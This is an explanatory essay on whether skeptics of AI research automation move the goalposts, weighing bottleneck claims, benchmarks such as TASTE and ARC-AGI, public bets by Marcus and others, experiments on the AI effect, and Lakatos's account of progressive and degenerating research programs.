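# Do skeptics of AI research automation move the goalposts?

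## What skeptics of AI research automation claim, and what counts as moving the goalposts

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, from choosing a question to interpreting the result, with little or no human help. Interest in it goes back to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good described a feedback loop in which a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a successor better than itself. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) connects Good's idea with current talk of AI improving itself, and notes that in May 2026 Anthropic credited its Claude models with 80% of the code that it merged into its own software. So few people still argue over whether AI can help with AI research. Short-timeline forecasters expect AI to take over the whole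 job within a few years. Skeptics doubt it, usually citing some capacity that AI lacks, and their critics complain that the capacity they cite keeps changing.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, recalls a dinner with a biologist who expected AI to take a long time. Asked what it would struggle with, she mentioned looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel sided with the biologist, but for a different reason. He argues that AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. Another lab will prepare its slides differently, and new small tasks will come up that have no training set. Human workers are valuable, in his view, because nobody has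 to build a training pipeline for each of these tasks.

A critic will see this as a retreat, because the biologist named a task, the researcher said that AI could do it, and Patel then asked for something else. Patel would say that the macrophages were only ever an example.

### The steps of a research project

An AI research project goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a question, for instance whether a model learns more from a smaller but cleaner set of texts.
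2. Design an experiment that could answer it.
3. Write the code.
4. Run the experiment.
5. Interpret the result, which includes deciding whether a difference is real or just noise.
6. Choose the next step: repeat the experiment, change it, or drop the idea.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) divide the capabilities needed for AI research into two groups. Implementation covers writing, debugging and running the code. Research taste covers everything else, which includes judging which problems and experiments are worth the effort and what to conclude from the results.

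Skeptics mostly no longer claim that implementation is the barrier to automating AI research. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will be superhuman engineers of large computing systems in a few years, but doesn't think this will make them very different in nature, and expects good ideas to become worth more than good execution. The earlier *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* listed failures including coding, self-debugging and judging outputs by eye, and predicted that models would overcome all of them within the year except "ideation and taste".

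Research taste includes both choosing a question and designing experiments to answer it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models a fixed research problem, let them propose experiments, and had a separate coding agent run them. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert with less than half the computing time. (The estimate is a factor of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is quite uncertain.) But the model did not have to find the problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn list among the limits of their test. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political science, the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. Although that is a different field, the results suggest that skeptics' strongest case is now about the choice of question.

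Some skeptics don't name a particular step. Patel says AI lacks continual learning, the ability to get lastingly better at a task through experience after training has ended. Researchers draw on that ability at every step. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in a note of September 2026, expects people to keep the "interstitial tasks", the work between tasks that is hard to formalize but still essential. In his view, people can hand AI anything they understand well enough to specify. This may well be true, but it is hard to test. Whenever AI takes over a piece of work, one can say that the piece must have been specifiable after all and that the bottleneck is now whatever is left. Narayanan makes a firmer prediction in the same note, that even full automation of tasks will bring no sudden jump.

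Other skeptics question what would follow from automating AI research. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, asks whether even a fully autonomous AI researcher would set off runaway progress, and estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three questions: whether AI will soon automate most AI research, whether superintelligence will quickly follow, and whether the world will then change within years. A skeptic can answer yes to the first and still doubt the other two. Naam's argument doesn't depend on AI lacking taste, so a new score on a test of taste doesn't affect it.

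### The three parts of a bottleneck claim

A complete bottleneck claim has three parts, which are that AI lacks a capacity, that research needs it, and that AI will lack it until some date. Patel's argument is a good example because it includes all three. Patel holds that models have no robust and efficient way to pick up the skills that a particular job requires. Short-timeline forecasters reply that an automated researcher could work out how to fix this. Patel finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's learning abilities would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. Patel also writes that human-level continual learning "may take another 5 to 10 years", which, counting from December 2025, means between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035.

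Each part can fail on its own, and each leaves its own way out.

A system that has a capacity refutes the claim that AI lacks it. For continual learning, that could be a model that spends a month in a job and gets lastingly better at it, without engineers retraining it for the purpose. A skeptic could avoid conceding by saying the learning wasn't "real", "robust" or "human-level". Patel expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and that would be progress but fall short of the human level. Patel deserves credit for saying this in advance, but the essay gives no measure of the human level, so a reader in 2030 could have trouble telling whether a model had reached it.

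Good research by a system that lacks a capacity would refute the claim that research needs that capacity. For example, if models that forget everything between sessions and rely on written notes produced a string of important results, that would show that research didn't need continual learning, or needed less of it than people thought. A skeptic can avoid this conclusion by narrowing the word "research", saying that the result was incremental, that a person picked the question, or that a computer could check the answer. Some of these replies are fair. A verifiable task, where success can be checked quickly and mechanically, is different from open-ended research, where the researcher has to settle part of the goal and the standard of success. But the claim that research needs the missing capacity is also the part of the case that skeptics most often leave without an argument. *Revisiting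 bottlenecks in automated AI research* is unusual in questioning it. The paper finds that models lack taste, but adds that this may not matter much for automated research.

A forecast that AI will acquire a capacity in five to ten years is clearly wrong if AI acquires it sooner. If the forecast was made in 2026, though, nobody can show before 2036 that ten years was too short. Someone can also give no date, or repeat "five to ten years away" every year.

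The claim asserts all three parts together, so it is false if any one of them is false. In practice, the speaker often replaces the failed part with a new one and keeps the conclusion. Whether that is learning or evasion depends on what the speaker said beforehand, and telling the two apart requires a test.

### What a test can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its construct is the ability its makers want to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and its construct is judgment about research proposals. A model picks the better proposal in each pair and scores when it agrees with experienced researchers. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's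 Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, which on 92 pairs is not far from the 50% expected from guessing. The score is an imperfect measure of judgment because a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. "AI has no real research taste" is not falsifiable as it stands, because it doesn't specify what observable behavior would count as real taste. A single score could refute the prediction "No model will score 77% on TASTE before 2028", but that prediction is about a benchmark. A skeptic who cares about taste has to say, before the score comes in, whether a 77% would change their mind about AI's research taste.

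Coding is a necessary test for a system meant to automate AI research, because anyone who does that research without help must be able to write working code. Failing the test therefore rules a system out, but passing removes only one obstacle, since plenty of good programmers are poor researchers.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), an evaluation from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether agents could invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempts reached 15% of the human method's gains. Matching it would have been strong evidence that they can invent training methods. Their failure is weaker evidence that they can't, since a capable human team with the same budget might also have missed that particular idea.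 The evaluation is therefore close to a *sufficient* test, in which a pass shows the capacity but a failure leaves the question open.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing necessary conditions with sufficient ones. Someone who cites Claude's 80% share of merged code as proof that the skeptics are wrong is treating coding as sufficient. The opposite mistake is to take the 15% as proof that models cannot invent anything. Saying "AI can't even do X" adds to the confusion, because it leaves unclear what the speaker would conclude if AI could. Patel admits to having made this kind of mistake. Patel once thought general understanding, reasoning and few-shot learning (picking up a task from a handful of examples) were "sufficient bottlenecks" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the essay defines as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge work jobs. Models got past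 them, but AGI did not arrive. Only people who had called those tests sufficient, rather than just necessary, have a claim to retract.

Moving the goalposts means changing the test of a claim after AI has passed it, so that the claim survives. To prove this, a critic has to show that a particular speaker offered the test as decisive, that AI passed it, and that the same speaker then asked for more. The dinner conversation doesn't qualify, because nobody had trained the classifier, the biologist never said that it would change her mind, and the new demand came from Patel. Such cases are common. When many skeptics each name a different missing capacity, they can look like one skeptic who keeps changing the test. Even a proven change of test may be reasonable. *Summits and Goalposts* (2026) accepts new criteria that come with new predictions and objects to those that only protect the old conclusion.

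### Turing's "various disabilities" and the AI effect

The argument is about as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered objections under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". They all grant that machines can do the things mentioned so far, then add that "you will never be able to make one to do X". Turing's examples of X include falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, and doing something really new. The last two resemble the continual learning and original ideas that skeptics ask for today.

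Turing replied that people seldom support their claims that machines will never do certain things. He thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were all built for narrow purposes and mostly had very little memory. This is a good reply to skeptics who say "never", but a much weaker one to those who say "not before 2031". Patel, for example, expects AGI within a decade or two. Turing's reply also wasn't evidence that the machines of 1950 could do any of these things.

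The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling something intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess and speech recognition are both examples. *Reimagining AI Futures*, a King's College London piece by the AI researcher Mike Cook, quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's version: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Cook's September 2026 essay "Why I love AI" describes AI as a field built on trying to make computers do what they can't do. In a response to Cook, *AI research is dead, long live AI*, Roth (2026) recalls being surprised to learn that finding the best route had once counted as AI research. Roth accepts that the field moves its goalposts but explains it differently. Roth argues that AI researchers pursue the tasks that matter to business and the state, and that since ChatGPT many of them treat artificial intelligence as having already arrived.

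If Cook is right, AI's own researchers keep moving the goalposts as a normal part of their work, even when nobody is arguing in bad faith. But the AI effect is about what people call intelligent, so it doesn't change a bottleneck claim, which is about a job. Deciding that chess is "just computation" doesn't change any forecast. Whether an AI company still needs people to choose its experiments in 2031 doesn't depend on what anyone calls intelligence by then.

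## The charge that skeptics retreat each time a benchmark falls

The charge grew out of the AI effect, which Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, called an "odd paradox", according to the encyclopedia article *AI effect*. The psychologist Benoît Monin noticed the effect when AlphaGo was beating the world's best players at the board game Go. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) quotes him as saying that people dismissed each new advance as "just mimicry and pattern matching". In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike.

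As a criticism of forecasts, the charge is that no result could count against a claim with no date and no test. People often cite AI's latest failure as support for such claims, but a failure is evidence for a claim only if a success would have been evidence against it.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* contains dated forecasts. A researcher there tried AI on tasks from their own work and guessed when it would succeed on the first attempt. For one task, rebuilding the interactive web interface of a complex economic model, the researcher guessed a 10% chance of success by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027. The researcher can try the task again on those dates to see whether AI succeeds.

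Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this charge against the common argument that AGI is far off because large language models (LLMs) can never become AGI and a "new paradigm" is needed. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he names two skeptics who think LLMs were a wrong turn, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asks how long one would take to arrive.

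His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a wait that has lasted *a* years has an even chance of lasting at least another *a* years. In one simple version, the chance that the wait ends within the next *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer, the design behind LLMs, is nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally big advance within three years. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, which gives a 25% chance within a little over five. On this reasoning, even someone who thinks AGI needs another advance as big as deep learning should give that advance a 25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s.

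These numbers are uncertain, since the length of one gap between discoveries is weak evidence of the length of the next. Alexander expects a growing number of researchers to make up for the remaining discoveries being harder, which is also a guess. But he is right that "needs a new paradigm" doesn't imply a date, so a skeptic who means "not before 2040" has to argue for 2040 separately.

### Skeptics who named a test

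Critics often cite LeCun. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that when you push a table, the things on it move too, that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun kept his conclusion, and Alexander describes him as expecting AGI to come from deep learning but not from LLMs. In LeCun's defense, the table illustrated a broader claim about learning from text, and a model can get the table right and still handle unfamiliar physical situations badly, but he chose the example himself and said that a model trained on text would never learn it.

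Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who study AI progress, made a more specific commitment in 2022, when they offered to bet against people with short timelines. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if no more than one milestone on their list happened by the end of 2025. The list included a high score on a set of competition problems called MATH, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a robot that could do the dishes at close to human speed. By mid-2025 models had come close to the maximum score on MATH, and Fortune (2026) recounts that they solved five of the six Olympiad problems that summer, a gold-medal score. Barnett had already conceded in March 2023, when he published *Conceding a short timelines bet early*, because he expected to lose and thought that any win would probably be on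 a technicality.

Marcus has published more tests than most skeptics. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between him and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

At those odds, Marcus comes out ahead on average if AI has more than a one in eleven chance of falling short, so he can take the bet without predicting that AI will fail. The tasks are also very hard. Three of them require work of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel quality, and AI can't complete eight tasks without doing at least one of the three. A reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage's announcement thought that any of these would go well beyond AGI. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win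 the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. But Metaculus also showed a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two items on Marcus's list before 2030. The forecasters apparently expected AI to pass several of his tests, but not enough of them by the end of 2027.

Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. That forecast, listed in the scorecard *2025 in AI predictions*, seems to have held. Some believers on the same scorecard did worse. One gave a 60% chance that within the year an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar reward.

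In May 2026 an OpenAI model overturned a long-held belief among mathematicians about the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called this "clearly impressive" and told readers to check the fine print. According to a machine-written summary of the post, PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus questions OpenAI's math discovery as marketing ploy*, he credited the result to a systematic search of avenues that mathematicians had overlooked because of their own beliefs. A critic who calls this a retreat would need to show that Marcus had earlier said AI could not do such a thing, and the terms of his bet have not changed.

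François Chollet, an AI researcher, has replaced his own test twice. His first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, was easy for people, but the best models at the time scored around 5%. *Summits and Goalposts* gives the later history. OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024. ARC-AGI-2 followed in early 2025, and models took about a year to come close to the human level. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and two leading models of that spring scored under half a percent. Chollet seems to fit the charge better than anyone else here, because he set a test, watched AI pass it, and set a harder one. But this would be a retreat only if he had first promised that passing the test would settle whether a model is generally intelligent, and a research benchmark doesn't come with that promise.

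None of these tests is about AI research. A more direct test in 2026 favored the skeptics. Researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers, whose answers were not online. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing for experiments. The original papers' authors graded the agent's papers and rejected both. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who co-led the study, told MIT Technology Review that the agent's papers were "nowhere close to the mark" for a top conference. Two papers is a tiny sample, and companies have released stronger models since.

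### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

Of all the skeptics' claims, "AI cannot produce new ideas" has held up worst this year. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay posted in November 2025, six months before the Erdős result, asked why LLMs had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field. It added that even a million times more training data and computing might not be enough.

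In July, Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that polynomial maps of a certain kind always have polynomial inverses. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg says in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* that this was "exactly the kind of thing I would expect AI to be able to do", and he distinguished finding a single counterexample from proving a theorem. He made this distinction in July, before the autumn's results, so although it can look like goalpost-moving, readers can check whether those later results are single counterexamples or proofs.

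The Navier–Stokes result of September falls near the line. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", with part of the fluid reaching infinite speed. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a group of OpenAI's agents found a case where they do, and that the company checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Proving the blow-up took a lot of mathematics, but one case was enough to settle the question.

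The Riemann hypothesis is clearly on the other side. It is the claim that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, a function closely tied to the prime numbers, lie on a single line. There are infinitely many such zeros, so no example could prove the hypothesis. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day, according to its own *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

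People contributed to both results and may have supplied the key ideas. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who works on fluid equations, called the Navier–Stokes proof a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion. But Scientific American reports that he also raised doubts about where the proof came from. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents may not have come up with the key idea. For the Riemann hypothesis, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which leaves it unclear who had which idea.

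A smaller result from August is better evidence on this point. A member of staff at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it improved a related result along the way. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) credits decades of earlier human research, and two of the company's mathematicians checked the paper. But Claude had not been asked for this result, and Anthropic describes it as unexpected. By any ordinary standard it was a correct new idea. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* commented that the Riemann hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than a week before. That was a fair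 description in August, but it was a poor basis for predicting what would happen by November.

LLMs do produce correct new ideas. This weakens the November 2025 essay less than it might seem, because the essay's main argument is about how fast AI learns, which a proof doesn't test. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top league. By the essay's generous estimate, a human professional needs 23 years, which makes AlphaStar more than 2,500 times slower. Live Science reports that the Navier–Stokes effort used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or roughly a century of agent time. A slow learner with enough computers can evidently do some kinds of research, which counts against the claim that research requires fast learning. But the essay says only that such a system can't do research "in the sense that a human does research",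 which is loose enough to allow for results like this one. The essay also gives AGI less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving by the end of 2032, and that forecast is still open.

The proofs also don't show that AI can choose which questions to work on. A mathematician posed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859, and a computer could check the answer. A skeptic who began to care about choosing questions only this autumn has moved the goalposts. But *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* had already identified ideation and taste as the abilities AI would likely still lack, so at least some skeptics raised this concern earlier.

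### Experiments on the AI effect

*The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023) tested whether news about AI changes which attributes people consider essential to being human. Of the 20 attributes it used, ten were shared with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten were distinctively human, such as having a personality or a sense of humor. In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher. In a later experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

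The ratings of the shared traits didn't fall, although the researchers had predicted they would. As Santoro told Simmons, people "didn't say logic is less central to human nature". In these experiments, people attached more importance to what machines lacked, but they didn't dismiss an ability once a machine had it, as the charge says people do.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, did find a drop. In their first experiment, 240 Chinese adults read that robots such as ChatGPT are highly capable, or that robots are still primitive, or read nothing. They then rated seven abilities, including planning and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average was 4.65 for those who read about capable robots, 5.20 for those who read about primitive ones and 5.01 for those who read nothing. The capable-robot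 group was 0.59 standard deviations below the primitive-robot group and 0.46 below the group that read nothing, a medium-sized effect. A second experiment with 350 people found a similar gap, 4.85 against 5.27.

Xu and colleagues explain the drop as a defense of human distinctiveness, but in the second experiment, the feeling that the line between people and machines was blurring accounted for only about a fifth of the effect. The scale also makes the drop hard to interpret, because participants rated whether an ability is more essential for humans or for robots. Someone who has just learned that robots can plan might lower their rating without thinking any less of human planning. Xu and colleagues suggest that their results differ from earlier ones because the earlier studies used abilities, such as computation, that people had long thought of as shared with machines.

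The nearest evidence on experts comes from art. *Moving the Goal Posts* looked at discussions on Reddit art forums and critics' reviews on the art site Artnet, and found that reviewers gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI after ChatGPT's release. The results of an experiment with sculptures were consistent with this. So expertise may not protect people from the effect, although other changes in the art world over the same period could also explain the before-and-after difference.

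None of these experiments tested AI researchers or collected forecasts. Participants said what makes people human, which is a question about values rather than about what will happen in AI research, and someone can sincerely come to care more about humor after reading about AI. The experiments make it more plausible that skeptics have a motive to look for something AI still lacks, but people with a motive can also be right. Short-timeline forecasters have motives too, and nobody ran these experiments on them.

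### Many skeptics, one conclusion

Different skeptics make different claims. LeCun doubts that machines can learn enough from text, Marcus thinks AGI will have to combine deep learning with something else, and Naam doubts that automated research would be self-reinforcing. A shift from one skeptic's claim to another's is not a retreat, and there are fewer retreats than the charge suggests when each person's claims are considered separately.

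| Source of the claim | Has AI passed the test? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, on the table | Yes, within about a year | Kept the broader conclusion |
| Barnett, on the 2022 bet | Yes, by mid-2025 | Had already conceded in 2023 |
| Marcus, on the ten tasks | Open until the end of 2027 | Kept the same tasks |
| Chollet, on ARC-AGI-1 | Yes, in late 2024 | Published two harder versions |
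| The November 2025 essay, on new ideas | Yes, in 2026 | AGI forecast still open |

LeCun made a clear mistake, and Chollet raised the bar, but neither had said these tests would settle the question. Still, five claims can't show how common retreat is. People who publish tests are probably more willing than most to admit a loss, and a table like this leaves out the vaguest skeptics.

Critics can reply that the pattern still needs explaining even if no individual skeptic moved the goalposts. When a group keeps its conclusion while its reasons keep failing, it may never have held the conclusion for those reasons. The experiments suggest that people want something to remain out of AI's reach. Another explanation is that the failed tests were all rough measures of a single real deficiency, which is more or less how Patel defends changing his mind about what AI lacks.

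Turnover among skeptics could also explain the pattern. Skeptics whose reasons fail can stop being skeptics, as Barnett did when he conceded. The remaining skeptics and any newcomers are then those whose reasons AI has not yet tested. From outside, this looks like one group inventing a new excuse each year, even if every member is honest. Following named people over several years would help to distinguish the explanations. If skeptics mostly give up their skepticism when AI passes their tests, the charge of retreat is wrong about them. If the same people stay and offer new reasons, the charge has some merit.

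The shared conclusion has also been true so far, since AI has not automated AI research. People who said each year that it wouldn't happen that year were right, sometimes for bad reasons. But several of the obstacles that were supposed to stop AI did not, and a skeptic who names another in 2027 will have to explain why it would stop AI when the others didn't.

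## The defence that raising the bar can be reasonable

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel defends raising the bar but grants that the complaint about moving goalposts is "often fair", since people easily forget how far AI has come in ten years. He says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Gemini 3 was out by December 2025, yet people were still doing most knowledge work. Patel concludes that general understanding, few-shot learning and reasoning were not enough, and that his old definition of AGI was too narrow.

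The inference is valid. If those capacities were enough to automate most office work, the automation should have followed once models had them, and it didn't. To keep the old definition, someone has to argue either that models scored well on tests of the capacities without having them, or that the automation is coming but companies are slow to adopt it.

Patel calls talk of slow adoption "cope". He argues that companies hire people all the time, even though a bad hire is expensive and hard to spot in advance. A model could read a company's files and messages in minutes, and every new copy would be as good as the one the company had already tested. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he would expect firms to spend trillions on models that could do their work. He put AI companies' revenue about four orders of magnitude short of that.

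The comparison with hiring is a bit unfair to the models, because companies have long experience managing people and very little managing software that makes mistakes no employee would make. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. But this is some evidence that slow adoption can't explain, because Epoch had already handed over the tasks. It is only one organization, though, and a research group's tasks are probably harder than most office work.

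The shortfall shows that something is missing, but not what. Patel proposes continual learning. An archived copy of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* has an extra passage that suggests another explanation. A large share of the value in knowledge work comes from the very best people, so comparing models with the median worker overstates their value. If so, models may just need to get better overall rather than gain a particular capacity, and Patel thinks their impact might be explosive once they match the top people. His evidence is therefore strong enough to reject the old definition, but it gives much less support to the claim that continual learning is the bottleneck.

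### Patel's forecast that he will shift again

Patel expects to raise the bar again. He predicts that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but won't have automated all knowledge work. He expects to say then that AGI also needs "X, Y, and Z".

Parts of this forecast can clearly fail. Patel was too skeptical if AI can do 95% of knowledge work jobs by 2030, and too optimistic if revenue is still in the tens of billions. Either outcome would count against his broader view that models get more impressive as fast as short-timeline forecasters predict, but more useful only as fast as skeptics predict.

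X, Y and Z could stand for any capacity, however, so the forecast tests Patel's view of how fast AI becomes useful but not any view of what AI lacks. If he says in 2030 that AI lacks long-term planning, for example, he will need new evidence for that claim, because announcing in 2025 that he would move the goalposts doesn't justify moving them.

To be consistent, someone who expects to discover more obstacles should already allow time for them. Patel seems to do this, since he expects AGI to take several years longer than continual learning, which leaves time for problems he can't yet name. A skeptic who announced a date based on one bottleneck, and added the next only when that date came near, would be making a worse forecast even if every bottleneck was real.

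### Lakatos on progressive and degenerating research programs

*Summits and Goalposts* takes its standard from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos noticed that scientists rarely give up a theory at the first failed prediction. They keep its core and change one of the assumptions around it. He thought this was often sensible, so he judged theories by what such changes lead to over time. A research program is progressive if the changes produce new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the changes only accommodate known results.

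The discovery of Neptune is the standard example of a progressive change. Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory said it should. Astronomers kept the theory, proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet had to be. In 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at that part of the sky and found it. Galle could test the proposal by looking in a specific place, which made it different from an excuse, though it must have looked a lot like one at the time.

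The standard example of degeneration is the epicycle. Astronomers who put the Earth at the center of the universe had to explain why planets sometimes seem to move backward, and did it with epicycles, small circles whose centers travel around larger ones. More circles gave a better fit to the recorded motions, but they didn't lead anyone to a new phenomenon. (Historians doubt that astronomers really kept piling up circles in this way, so it is best to treat the example as an illustration.)

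A progressive change can still turn out to be wrong. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the astronomers who had calculated Neptune's position, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for Vulcan, but it wasn't there. Einstein's general relativity later explained the oddity. Proposing Vulcan was as legitimate as proposing Neptune, because astronomers could test either proposal by looking for the planet.

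*Summits and Goalposts* applies this to AI with the image of a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top until a climber gets there. When AI comes close to a human ability, people can notice a requirement that they had always held without knowing it. In the essay's example, a student in a seminar on AI companions had made friends online, purely through text, and realized that these friends would be hurt if one of them came to town and didn't suggest meeting. Nobody had needed to say so before there were chatbots to compare with. The essay predicts that a critic who discovers such a requirement will turn it into a new test.

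Lakatos's standard helps less when the revision is new. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that it sets no time limit, so defenders of a program that has produced nothing for years can always say it is about to recover. The claim that AI still lacks something also has no time limit, so skeptics can always keep making it.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles as a test case

*Summits and Goalposts* uses Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles as its example of legitimate revision. When the essay came out in May 2026, AI had not yet matched people on the third version. It since has, so the series is now a better test of the argument.

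| Version | Built to test | Best AI at launch | When AI caught up | Best score, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Working out a new rule from a few examples | About 5% | Late 2024 | Effectively saturated |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combining several rules | Single digits | Around spring 2026 | 91.25% in the annual contest |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Exploring a game without instructions | 0.5% | September 2026 | 81.2%, or 100% with added memory features |

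The December scores on the second and third versions are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the spring, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had already described the first two versions as effectively saturated.

Chollet based the first version on a definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help. The design implied that training models on ever more text would not be enough, and this held up well. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version, scores rose sharply only with models that reason step by step before answering,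 such as OpenAI's o3. Models that don't reason this way still did poorly in March 2026.

The second version kept the grids but needs several steps of reasoning, and takes people about 300 seconds per puzzle. In December 2024, before the second version came out, Chollet announced o3's high score on the first in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. He wrote there that o3 might score under 30% on the next version even with a lot of computing, while a smart person could still score over 95%. The following April, o3 scored about 3%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, compared with an average of 60% for ordinary people.

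The prediction came true, but it was not very risky. Chollet had early data, and the foundation deliberately looks for puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (ARC Prize, 2025), so low AI scores were to be expected. A riskier prediction would have said how long the puzzles would stay hard for AI. The 3% is also for o3 at medium effort. At high effort, o3 mostly timed out or gave no answer.

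The foundation released a preview of the third version in July 2025, before any AI had beaten the second. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that as late as that November, the best contest entry on the second version had reached only 24%. The new version replaced static puzzles with small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, build a model of how the game works, decide what to aim for, and plan. The score for each level is the number of actions a typical good human player needs divided by the number the AI takes, with the result squared. An AI that needs 100 actions where the person needs 10 gets 1%.

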